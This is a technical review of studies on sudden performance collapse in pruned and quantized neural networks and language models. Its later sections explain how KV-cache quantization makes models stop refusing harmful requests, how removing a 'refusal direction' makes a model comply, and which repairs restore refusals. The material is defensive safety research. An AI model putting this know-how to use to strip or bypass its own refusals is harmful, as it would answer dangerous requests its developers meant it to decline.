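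Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, applied this idea to two small image classifiers, one with four fully connected layers and one with five layers that include convolutions. They trained each on two ten-class sets of handwritten characters, MNIST and KMNIST. They removed the weakest connections in 5,000 equal steps and retrained the remaining ones after each step. The networks lost little accuracy until only about 2% of the connections remained. On MNIST, the fully connected network collapsed at a density below 1%. On KMNIST, its accuracy declined more smoothly, then collapsed sharply near 1.2%.

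Close to the collapse, the researchers model accuracy as

$$A \propto (p - p_c)^{\mu}$$

where $p$ is the density, $p_c$ is the critical density and the exponent $\mu$ sets the shape of the decline. Suppose that $p_c$ is 1% and $\mu$ is 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. Accuracy then halves whenever the distance to the critical density shrinks to a quarter. It halves between 2% and 1.25% density, and again between 1.25% and about 1.06%. The second halving takes a quarter as much pruning as the first, so the curve gets steeper and steeper as it approaches $p_c$. (In practice accuracy can't fall to zero, since guessing among ten classes gives 10%.)

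The networks also came to predict only some of the ten classes. Pesce and colleagues found that how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes collapsed along with accuracy.

This picture may not apply directly to language models. The networks in the study are tiny, and a true phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Researchers usually test for one by repeating the experiment on larger and larger networks to see whether the transition gets sharper, but the study used only one size of each network. In one of the four cases, the fully connected network on KMNIST, the data were too noisy to give a reliable exponent. Without retraining, performance also fell quickly and the critical behaviour was obscured. Developers usually prune language models once and don't retrain them.

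Whether a sparse network can be trained depends on how its connections are distributed among neurons as well as on density, whereas in the street grid density alone determines whether a route exists. Sparse networks with randomly chosen connections could not be trained. Shuffling where the connections led, while keeping the number that pruning had left at each neuron, produced networks of the same size that could be trained, though less well than the original.

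### Perplexity in language models

Early results on large language models showed that the point of collapse depends on the pruning method. When Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. SparseGPT reached 60% sparsity with a minor loss of accuracy.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models*, found the same kind of difference in Llama-2 7B. They pruned the model to sparsity levels from 10% to 80%, in steps of 10 points, and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

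| Sparsity | Magnitude pruning | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 14.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 60% | 3,676 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 70% | 52,423 | 57.2 | 15.9 |
| 80% | no valid result | 4,262 | 50.2 |

With magnitude pruning, the model broke down between 50% and 60% sparsity. At 70%, its perplexity was above 32,000, which is worse than giving every token in Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability.

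Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average prediction loss, so it can make a decline look more abrupt than it is. Taking its logarithm gives the loss itself. Between 50% and 60% sparsity, the loss rose by 5.5 with magnitude pruning, 0.38 with Wanda and 0.25 with SparseGPT, so magnitude pruning shows a clear break on either scale. With SparseGPT, the loss rose by 0.25, then 0.71, then 1.15 over the last three increases in sparsity, accelerating steadily with no obvious threshold.

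These figures also overstate how well Wanda and SparseGPT perform, because the calibration text came from the same dataset as the test text. When Ma and colleagues calibrated on a different dataset, SparseGPT's perplexity at 80% sparsity was 271 instead of 50.

### Reasoning models

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model can still work through a long problem. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang, Kwek and colleagues, 2025) used SparseGPT to prune two models that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, one based on Llama with 70 billion weights and one on Qwen with 32 billion. The table shows the models' accuracy on two of the paper's tests. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and Temporal Sequences is a set of multiple-choice puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere.

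| Sparsity | Llama, AIME | Qwen, AIME | Llama, Temporal | Qwen, Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 10% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 30% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 40% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 97.2% | 96.0% |
| 60% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.6% | 87.2% |
| 70% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 80% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 2.0% |

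On AIME, Llama lost more than half its score between 40% and 50% sparsity, and Qwen lost somewhat less than half. Llama lost 30 percentage points in that step and almost 27 in the next, so its score fell at about the same rate from 40% to 60% sparsity, although Zhang and colleagues call the first step its collapse point. The size of each drop is uncertain because these are single runs, in which 30 points means nine problems. The low scores at 50% sparsity are real, since averages over three runs were 23.3% for Llama and 25.6% for Qwen.

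The drop on Temporal Sequences is much more abrupt. Llama lost fewer than 5 points by 60% sparsity, then another 80 by 70%. That left it at 15.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The drop could have happened anywhere between 60% and 70%, but no one could have predicted it from the scores up to 60%.

Other abilities declined at different sparsity levels, so a pruned model can score almost as well as before on one test and very poorly on another. Llama's accuracy on FOLIO, a logical reasoning test, fell from 79% at 30% sparsity to 65% at 60% and 50% at 70%. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine several facts from memory, the share of exact answers fell from 14% at 30% sparsity to 6% at 40%, before the AIME score had changed much.

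### Removing blocks one at a time

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, pruned in smaller steps, removing one block (about 3% of the total) at a time from Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Qwen3-4B. After each removal, they recalculated Block Influence and next removed the block that changed its input least. If accuracy fell too much in one step, they restarted with a different set of blocks so they could prune as far as possible before the collapse.

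To see where in the model an answer takes shape, they used multiple-choice questions and a measure they call the decision margin:

$$\text{margin} = \text{average of } \left(s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{best wrong}}\right)$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's score for the correct option, $s_{\text{best wrong}}$ is its highest score for any wrong option, and the average is over all questions. If the correct option scores 3 and the best wrong one scores 5, the question contributes −2 to the average. The researchers calculated the margin after every block by passing the intermediate values straight to the model's output layer.

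In the unpruned models, the average margin is negative in the early blocks and jumps above zero at block 18 of 32 in Llama-3, block 19 of 32 in Llama-2, and block 30 of 36 in Qwen3. Removing blocks after the jump lowered the final margin but usually left it positive. When pruning reached the blocks before the jump, the margin stayed negative to the end of the model and accuracy collapsed. Llama-3 and Llama-2 still worked with 12.5% of their blocks removed and had collapsed by 37.5%. Qwen3, whose jump comes later, still worked at 11.1% and had collapsed by 30.6%. The collapsed models tended to choose the same option whatever the question, much as the small image classifiers no longer used all their classes.

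The most precisely located change appears after fine-tuning, which partly restored Llama-3's positive margin when 12 of its 32 blocks had been removed but not when 13 had. But the first 12 blocks removed all came from the second half of the model, while the thirteenth came from the first half, so the change may depend more on which block was removed than on how many were. Single removals also suggest that the choice of block matters. Average accuracy over seven tests was 68.7% after removing only block 17 of Llama-3 and 75.9% after removing only block 19.

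Shi and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.96 between the position of the jump and the share of blocks a model could lose before collapsing. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because each data point is one model on one task, and the points come from only three models. The study didn't cover free-form answers.

### Cliffs in image models and combined sparsity

Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, describe a "performance cliff" in image models. Under structured pruning, they place it at about 90% sparsity for VGG16, an older convolutional network, and about 60% for a vision transformer. Under unstructured pruning, the cliff they report for VGG16 is near 98%. They mostly pruned in rounds, removing 30% of the remaining weights each time (10% for the transformer) and then retraining, and they took extra measurements near the cliff.

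The cliff may depend on the pruning method, although the researchers suggest that it is a property of the model. When they pruned VGG16 with LAMP, which adapts sparsity to each layer, it still classified 91.3% of images correctly at 99.0% sparsity and 89.6% at 99.43%, well past the supposed cliff.

How steep a cliff looks at such high sparsity also depends on the scale used to plot it. Another of their networks, ResNet20, fell from 83.3% to 77.6% accuracy between 98.08% and 98.83% sparsity. It lost almost 6 points of accuracy for less than 1 point of sparsity, but density fell from 1.92% to 1.17% over that range, which means pruning removed 39% of the remaining weights. The same applies to the collapse that Pesce and colleagues reported near 1% density, since going from 2% to 1% removes half of the remaining weights.

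A study of Llama-3.1 8B uses similar language for a much gentler decline. Han, Hu and Shen (2026), in *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression*, combined structured compression of the weights with "token sparsity", in which a small added network decides which tokens skip each layer. (Skipping saves computation but leaves the text intact, so it is not context pruning.) If $s_p$ and $s_t$ are the two kinds of sparsity, the total saving is

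$$S = 1 - (1 - s_p)(1 - s_t)$$

Combining 30% weight sparsity with 28.6% token sparsity saves 50% of the computation. In tests that kept the same saving but varied weight sparsity from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points, this nearly even split gave the best accuracy, 74.8%. Weight compression alone gave 70.8%, and token skipping alone gave 67.5%.

Combining the two methods also moved the start of the decline on multiple-choice tests from about 20% total sparsity to about 30%. The model lost about 10% of its original performance up to 30% sparsity and another 25% between 30% and 60%, a drop the researchers call "sharp". The decline therefore steepened to about two and a half times its earlier rate. On language modelling, scored by perplexity, the decline was roughly linear after the first 10 points of sparsity.

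### Three possible causes

Models can often lose some parts without much harm because other parts do similar work. In a language model, each block adds its output to a running total passed from block to block, so removing one block leaves the rest of the total in place. Ma and colleagues also cite work showing that later parts of a model can compensate for missing ones. This explains the long plateau but not a sudden collapse, for which researchers have suggested three possible causes.

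Damaging one part of a network can ruin the whole if all information must pass through that part. Liu and colleagues compared internal values before and after pruning and found severe changes in only a few layers. In two layers they examined, more than half of the values had flipped sign, compared with 28% in the next layer.

Quantizing a small part of a language model can greatly reduce its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues rounded a single grid of weights in the final block of an 8-billion-weight reasoning model to 3 bits. The grid holds 0.7% of the model's weights, but average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 48.9%. Rounding the corresponding grid in the first block lowered it to 50.5%, so the final block isn't the only weak point. Pruning might cause a sudden loss of accuracy when it removes weights from such a part, though this experiment removed none.

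**Errors can accumulate over depth.** Each block works on the output of the blocks before it and can enlarge or shrink the errors it inherits. If every block enlarges an error by 5%, the error grows almost fivefold after 32 blocks. At 10% per block, it grows 21-fold. A modest increase in amplification per block can therefore make the error at the output much larger.

The closest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who added random noise to the values inside unpruned models. Even weak noise in the blocks before the decision jump reduced the margin, while the later blocks tolerated much stronger noise. Errors that start early pass through more blocks, which could explain the difference, but the early blocks' work may also be easier to disrupt. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but measuring the error after every block at each level of sparsity would.

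**Long answers in which one mistake is fatal.** If a solution takes 50 steps and every step must be right, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 50:

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 61% |
| 97% | 22% |
| 95% | 8% |

A four-point drop in accuracy at each step might barely show up on a short test, but it removes most of the model's ability to finish the problem. This fits the finding that AIME scores fell at lower sparsity than Temporal Sequences scores, although AIME problems are also harder in other ways.

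The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects them, but reasoning models often check their work. If a model with 95% accuracy per step fixed half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step would be 97.5%, and it would finish 28% of the problems correctly.

Compounding doesn't explain the plateau either. If accuracy per step fell steadily from the first weight removed, the final score would drop fastest at the start. For the score on long solutions to hold until 40% sparsity and then drop, accuracy per step must also stay almost constant and then begin to fall. Compounding greatly magnifies that fall and makes the collapse appear at a lower sparsity.

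### The case for common thresholds

*Phase transitions in large language model compression*, a 2026 perspective article in *npj Artificial Intelligence* by the same researchers as the Llama-2 measurements, argues that pruning, quantization and low-rank compression each use up a different kind of redundancy and each have a critical point beyond which performance collapses. *Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) puts these points at 30–45% sparsity for structured pruning, 55–65% for unstructured pruning, 3 bits for quantization and a 16–40% reduction for low-rank compression.

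The range for unstructured pruning roughly matches where Llama-2 collapsed under magnitude pruning, but it works less well as a general rule. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, Llama-2's perplexity at 70% sparsity ranged from 8 to over 52,000 depending on the pruning method. The effect also depends on the task. AIME scores had more than halved by 50% sparsity, while Temporal Sequences scores were nearly unaffected at 60%. Ma and colleagues' 2025 paper also put the collapse under structured pruning at about 50%, above the later range.

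The 3-bit threshold for quantization also depends on the method. Going from 3 to 2 bits raised Llama-2's perplexity from 7.6 to 1,784 with GPTQ, but only from 5.5 to 5.9 in the GGUF format. This may be partly because "2-bit" GGUF files often store some weights at higher precision. The "2-bit" file for Qwen2.5 14B is 5.77 gigabytes, or about 3 bits per weight.

The idea that larger models collapse later has better support. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that covers the perspective article, reports that a 70-billion-weight model kept 90% of its accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, at 2 bits, while models with under 10 billion weights lost 25%. The earlier paper's figures show a similar tendency. Between the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, Qwen2.5's MMLU score fell from 57.9% to 31.5% at 1.5 billion weights but only from 81.9% to 81.8% at 72 billion. However,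 the 32-billion version lost more than the 14-billion one. These results are for quantization and don't establish that larger models also tolerate more pruning.

The perspective article proposes combining several methods while keeping each below its critical point. This works best if the methods use up separate reserves, but Han and colleagues found that two of them, pruning and token skipping, interfered with each other. When no tokens skipped layers, a version of Llama-3.1 with 10% of its weights removed kept 95% of the unpruned model's score. This fell to 84% when both models used 40% token skipping. Pruning had evidently already used up some of the reserve that token skipping relied on.

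Gupta tried to predict which parts of a model would collapse first. The proposed measure combines how many distinct features an attention head represents, how evenly it uses them and how consistently they appear across inputs. Heads with high scores should have less spare capacity and so fail earlier. In GPT-2 Medium, the measure was almost unrelated to Wanda's scores (a correlation of −0.05 over 384 heads), so it captures something different. But allocating compression by this measure did not improve perplexity, which Gupta attributes to the small test model. The predicted order of collapse remains unconfirmed.

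The published critical points are best used as rough guides to which densities to test. Calling them phase transitions in the physical sense would take more evidence, such as a change that gets sharper in larger models or follows the same power law across models.

### Which drops are sharp

We can't locate a drop more precisely than the distance in density between the measurements on either side of it. The table compares that distance with the size of the drop.

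| Experiment | Distance between measurements | Drop | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifiers, pruned and retrained | 0.02 points | Collapse near 1% density | Sharp, but only the last 1–2% of connections are involved |
| Llama-2 7B, magnitude pruning | 10 points | Perplexity 14.9 to 3,676 | Sharp, somewhere between 50% and 60% |
| Llama-2 7B, SparseGPT | 10 points | Perplexity 15.9 to 50.2 | Accelerating decline with no clear threshold |
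| Llama 70B, Temporal Sequences | 10 points | 95.6% to 15.6% | Sharp, somewhere between 60% and 70% |
| Llama 70B, AIME | 10 points | 56.7% to 26.7%, then 0% | Fast decline over 20 points, coarsely sampled |
| Llama-3 8B, blocks removed | One block, about 3 points | Fine-tuning stops restoring the margin | Sharp, but may reflect which block was removed |
| Llama-3.1 8B, combined sparsity | 10 points | 25% of performance over 30 points | Gradual |

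Pruned language models can lose abilities suddenly. The clearest cases are magnitude pruning of Llama-2 and the Temporal Sequences scores, where performance changed far more in one step than the earlier steps suggested it would. In both cases, the drop falls between two measurements 10 points of sparsity apart, so it could span the whole interval or only a small part of it. Sampling every 1 or 2 points between 50% and 70% sparsity, with several calibration sets, would show how narrow these drops are.

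## Why refusals can disappear suddenly

Refusals can collapse within a narrow range of compression, just as abilities do. The best evidence comes from Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They left the weights unchanged and rounded only the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. They leave pruning to future work, so their results alone don't show that it has the same effect.

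### Refusals at fewer and fewer bits

Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Their five sets of prompts hold 1,894 in total: 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, the 450 prompts of XSTest, 541 tests of instruction following and 63 prompts of their own. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200 answers. The main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into answers:

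$$\text{flip rate at } b \text{ bits} = \frac{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits and answered at } b \text{ bits}}{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits}}$$

The table shows the results on AdvBench, along with perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| | Refused at 16 bits | Flipped at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits | Perplexity at 16, 4, 3 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.5; 44,985; 69,767; 52,878 |
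| Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.2; 5.4; 7.0; 138 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | 3.7; 4.1; 9.6; 396 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 91.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | 5.3; 5.5; 6.7; 225 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 96.9% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.5; 6.6; 27; 811 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.9; 7.5; 62; 94,349 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | 4.6; 4.7; 11; 18,068 |
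| Llama-3.1 8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.4; 7.2; 31; 1,634 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.7; 7.9; 12; 2,589 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.7; 4.1; 13; 9,941 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | 10.0; 10.3; 12; 100 |

Refusals start to collapse at different bit-widths in different models. Gemma kept almost all its refusals at 3 bits and lost 92% of them at 2 bits. Qwen 7B began to lose refusals at 6 bits. On a small set of direct harmful requests, it refused 18 before quantization. It lost none of those refusals at 8 bits, five at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits.

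The problem also occurs in vLLM, a popular program that companies use to run models. When Xu and colleagues switched on its 8-bit cache, Qwen 7B lost 30 of its 99 refusals in one number format and seven in another. These formats use most of their 8 bits for a number's sign and scale, leaving two or three for its digits, so they round more coarsely than the evenly spaced 8-bit grid in the table.

Xu and colleagues emphasize Mistral's 4-bit result most, because the model lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original. But its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. The published rates imply that 50 prompts went from refusal to answer and about 44 went the other way. Mistral therefore changed its decision on almost a fifth of the prompts without becoming much more permissive on average, which is still a concern for anyone who relies on it to refuse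 a particular prompt.

Refusals do collapse at 2 bits, but the models have lost much else by then. At 2 bits, every model's perplexity is at least about ten times its original value. Qwen 7B had already broken down by 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803. It is more troubling when a model loses refusals but still predicts text well. For example, Yi 9B at 3 bits lost a fifth of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only a quarter.

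### Refusing the harmless and answering the harmful

At 2 bits, Yi 9B refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2.0%, and answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had refused before. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer tell harmless prompts from unsafe ones, since becoming more cautious or more permissive would not have increased both kinds of error.

Some of this over-refusal is probably garbled text. Xu and colleagues examined 16 odd cases on Llama and found that WildGuard tends to label garbled answers as refusals. When only the keys were rounded, the model wrote fluent harmful answers averaging 1,137 characters. Rounding the values too produced garbled answers averaging 76 characters, which WildGuard counted as refusals. Yi's perplexity at 2 bits was 225, so many of its "refusals" may also be garbled text. At 3 bits, where Yi still wrote well, it refused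 no more harmless prompts than before but answered 23.5% of the unsafe ones it used to refuse.

A model that gives a fluent harmful answer may no longer recognize the request as dangerous, or it may recognize the danger and answer anyway. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell these apart. The method finds the words that most closely match the model's internal values just before it starts to answer, then checks whether words about risk and illegality are more common for dangerous prompts than for harmless ones that sound alarming. The paper applies this to six models with weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but no one has yet applied it to a collapse in refusals as sharp as Gemma's.

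### Refusal directions and outlier channels

Xu and colleagues explain the collapse by where a model keeps the information it needs to refuse. Earlier research had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal values, and Chhabra and Khalili use the same method to study compression. It averages the internal values over harmful prompts, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts:

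$$r = \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(x_{\text{harmless}})$$

Removing the component along $r$ while the model runs makes it answer harmful requests, and adding $r$ makes it refuse harmless ones. Refusal may depend on more than one direction, however. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request a model should decline and compares the features behind them. Xu and colleagues' argument requires only that refusal depends on few directions compared with the thousands a model has.

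If rounding adds equal random error in every direction, it does the most harm where the signal is weakest. If each refusal direction carries a hundredth of the average energy (the squared size of the values), its signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times worse than average. Perplexity depends on all directions, so it could stay nearly flat while refusals suffer. Xu and colleagues put the difference at 100 to 1,000 times, but they assumed a range of energies that would explain the gap they had seen between perplexity and refusals, rather than deriving the figure from measured energy in the refusal directions.

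Their account of outliers has better support. A channel is one position in the list of numbers that makes up a key or value, and a few channels have far larger values than the rest. If all channels share one grid, the largest range $R$ determines the rounding step at $b$ bits:

$$\text{step} = \frac{R}{2^b - 1}$$

Suppose an ordinary channel with values between −1 and 1 shares a 4-bit grid with an outlier channel with values between −50 and 50. The grid's step is 100/15, or about 6.7, so every value in the ordinary channel rounds to zero. A separate grid would give that channel a step of 0.13 and preserve most of its information. If the channel helps the model refuse, sharing a grid with the outlier can stop the model from refusing.

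Xu and colleagues tested this by rounding the keys and values in the first block of Qwen 7B to 3 bits, leaving the other 27 blocks unchanged. When all channels shared one step size, this flipped 83% of the refusals on AdvBench. Giving each channel its own step size reduced that to 21%. Rounding only the outliers, the top 5% of channels, flipped 16%, while rounding all the others flipped 75%. Rounding a random half of the channels flipped 49%, but rounding the half with the smallest values flipped none. Refusal in this block therefore seems to depend mostly on channels that are fairly large but not outliers.

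Nearly all of the damage to Qwen comes from the keys. Rounding only the keys to 4 bits flipped 92% of its refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. Keys determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and their rounding errors were far larger than those of the values.

The rounding error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times larger in Qwen's most sensitive block than in Mistral's. The total rounding error was 4.5 times larger, so most of the difference comes from Qwen having more error overall. Less than a factor of two comes from Qwen's error being more closely aligned with the refusal direction.

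### Three failure modes and their repair

A model can lose refusals for different reasons, and the repair depends on the reason. To find it, Xu and colleagues first round one block at a time and count the flips. They then take the most sensitive block and compare a shared step with a separate step for each channel:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{flip rate with separate steps}}{\text{flip rate with a shared step}}$$

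Per-channel reduction (PCR) is the percentage by which separate steps lower the flip rate. In Gemma, separate steps prevented every flip in the most sensitive block, for a PCR of 100%. In Qwen 7B, they cut the flip rate from 69% to 31% on the researchers' own prompts, for a PCR of about 55%. The number of blocks that cause many flips on their own also matters.

| Failure mode | Where the refusal information lies | Repair |
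|---|---|---|
| Outliers crush safety | In ordinary channels, which the shared step rounds away | A separate step for every group of 64 channels |
| Outliers carry safety | In the outlier channels themselves, so finer steps help little | Keep the most important blocks at 16 bits |
| Dilution over many blocks | In many blocks, each of which suffers a little | Both repairs together, or more bits everywhere |

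The repairs require no training. Keeping Qwen's first two blocks at 16 bits lowered its flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache 7% larger. Using separate quantization steps for groups of channels lowered Gemma's rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7% and took about 3% more memory. Mistral's rate fell only from 15.2% to 7.3%. Phi needed 15 of its 32 blocks kept at 16 bits, which made its cache 47% larger.

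The repairs are more convincing than the classification. Safety is supposed to depend on outliers in models with a PCR below 30%, but the lowest PCR in the study is 50%, so this failure mode has no clear example. Xu and colleagues also set the cut-offs using the models they then classified. They tried the procedure on one new model, OLMo-2 7B, where the recommended repair removed 97% of the flips. In another test, they replaced their quantizer with KIVI, which gives each key channel its own step size. This should suit models with a high PCR, but at 2 bits it removed 97% of the flips in Gemma and only 22% in DeepSeek, which has a PCR of 87.5%.

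### How gradual damage can cause a sudden loss

Gemma's refusals persist at 3 bits but disappear at 2. The likely explanation involves the refusal margin, which is how much more likely a model is to refuse a prompt than to answer it, measured in log-odds. A margin of 4 means that refusal is about 55 times as likely as an answer. Compression can shrink the margin a lot without any visible effect, because the model refuses as long as the margin stays above zero.

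Suppose that a model's margins on harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that compression lowers every margin by the same amount $b$. (From here on, $b$ is this loss of margin, not a number of bits.) The model then answers every request whose original margin was below $b$, and their share is

$$P(\text{margin} < b) = \Phi\left(\frac{b - 4}{\sigma}\right)$$

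where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table compares a model whose margins lie close together with one whose margins vary widely.

| Loss of margin, $b$ | Answered if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Answered if $\sigma$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 2% | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 98% | 63% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% |

The damage to each prompt grows at the same steady rate in both models. As $b$ goes from 3 to 5, the first model goes from answering 2% of harmful requests to answering 98%, while the second goes from 37% to 63%. Refusals can therefore disappear suddenly even when the damage grows steadily, if many prompts are about equally far from being answered.

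Xu and colleagues derive a similar result, but they treat rounding as random noise that is as likely to raise a margin as to lower it. If the noise has standard deviation $s$, a refused prompt with margin $m$ flips with probability $\Phi(-m/s)$, which is below one half because $m$ is positive. On average, such noise would flip fewer than half of the refusals, but ten of the eleven models lost more than half at 2 bits. Something must also push the margins down, which is why the illustration uses a shift.

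Two studies of quantization found such a shift, though neither measured refusals. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which examines how far a small decision-making model can be compressed, compared margins before and after rounding the weights. The new margin was roughly the old one plus a constant, which fell from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits. At 3 bits this rule explained only 39% of the variation, so individual margins also varied widely around it. *HiFA4* (2026), which presents a method for 4-bit attention, found that simple 4-bit rounding narrowed the gap between a model's first and second choices on two benchmarks, even on questions the model still answered correctly.

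With both a shift and noise, the formula becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{b - 4}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}\right)$$

so noise makes the change more gradual. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the share answered rises from 19% to 81% between $b$ = 3 and $b$ = 5, instead of from 2% to 98%.

The most direct test of the link between margins and flips used reward models, which score answers so that a system can choose the better one. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight of them to 4 bits and checked whether the sign of each score difference flipped. Between 89% and 100% of the flips happened where the original difference was less than twice the standard deviation of the rounding noise. The formula that predicts flips from this noise overestimated their number in all 30 combinations of reward model and quantizer. It was less accurate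 for ordinary chat models acting as judges. In one case it predicted that 24% of decisions would flip, but 38% did, partly because decisions with large margins flipped too.

Shewale and colleagues also found that smaller models make a larger share of their decisions near the boundary. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, 25% of decisions were within two standard deviations of the noise, compared with 7% in a model with 8 billion. Small chat models might be more fragile for the same reason, but refusals would have to be measured separately.

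The KV cache results offer some indirect support for this. If a model refuses only 63% of harmful requests, as Mistral does, many prompts probably lie close to the refusal boundary on both sides. Apart from Qwen 7B, the two models that refused least often at 16 bits, Mistral and Mixtral, lost the largest share of their refusals at 4 bits. The same pattern appears when one model faces different prompts. Phi refused 97% of AdvBench requests and lost 4.8% of those refusals at 4 bits. On HarmBench, it refused 63% and lost 15.8%. Xu and colleagues don't report any model's distribution of refusal margins, which would be more direct evidence.

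### Whether this is a phase transition

Xu and colleagues call the collapses phase transitions. For Gemma, their evidence is a flip rate of 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2, with nothing measured in between. The rounding step, which is the source of the error, grows 2.3 times over that interval, from $R/7$ to $R/3$, so the large change in behaviour doesn't show a discontinuity.

A smooth curve can fit both of Gemma's flip rates. Suppose margins are normally distributed and the loss of margin is proportional to the rounding step. Matching the two rates then requires an average margin of about 5.3 standard deviations, and a loss of margin of 2.9 standard deviations at 3 bits and 6.7 at 2 bits. A 3-bit grid has eight levels and a 2-bit grid has four, so a researcher could also test grids with seven, six and five levels. The table gives the flip rates expected under these assumptions.

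| Levels in the grid | Step compared with 3 bits | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (3 bits) | 1.00 | 0.8% (measured) |
| 7 | 1.17 | 3% (predicted) |
| 6 | 1.40 | 10% (predicted) |
| 5 | 1.75 | 39% (predicted) |
| 4 (2 bits) | 2.33 | 91.8% (measured) |

Because the assumptions leave two quantities free, they can fit any two points like these, so the fit is no evidence that they are true. But it does show that the published data are consistent with a steep but continuous decline as well as a real jump. Running Gemma with five, six and seven levels would be an easy way to tell which it is.

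Where finer measurements exist, the change looks continuous. Qwen 7B followed all the instructions in 70% of prompts at 16 bits, 60% at 8 bits, 31% at 7 bits and 17% at 6 bits, a decline that Xu and colleagues describe as "steep but continuous". Without the result at 7 bits, the drop from 60% to 17% would have looked sudden. This test measures instruction following, not refusals, but it is the only one in the study with a measurement at 7 bits.

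The number of bits alone doesn't determine where refusals drop. Gemma kept 97% of its refusals at 2 bits when each group of 64 channels had its own quantization step. How sharp the drop is also depends on the prompts. At 3 bits, Qwen 72B lost 1.2% of its refusals on AdvBench but 14.5% on HarmBench. At 2 bits, it lost over 90% on both.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the collapse is sharper when refusal depends on a single block, because the margins then vary less from prompt to prompt. Qwen 7B fits this, since damage to its first block alone flips most refusals. At 4 bits, all 465 of its flipped answers differed from the originals at the first token, while Mistral's typically diverged after a few tokens. Gemma fits less well. Its collapse is among the sharpest in the study, but rounding its most sensitive block to 3 bits flipped only 5.4% of refusals. Its margins may still lie close together,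 but dependence on one block probably doesn't explain its collapse.

What happened to Gemma and Qwen 72B can fairly be called a threshold effect, since their flip rates at higher precision did not predict their behavior at 2 bits. The measurements don't support the stronger term "phase transition."

### What carries over to pruning

The margin argument applies to any compression method. If many prompts have similar refusal margins and pruning gradually lowers them, the model will keep refusing those prompts at first, then stop over a narrow range of sparsity. Dhoka and colleagues removed blocks from four models, and all four refused fewer unsafe prompts afterward, which is consistent with lower margins. But no one seems to have measured how refusal margins change as sparsity rises, so how far they fall and how much they vary across prompts are both unknown.

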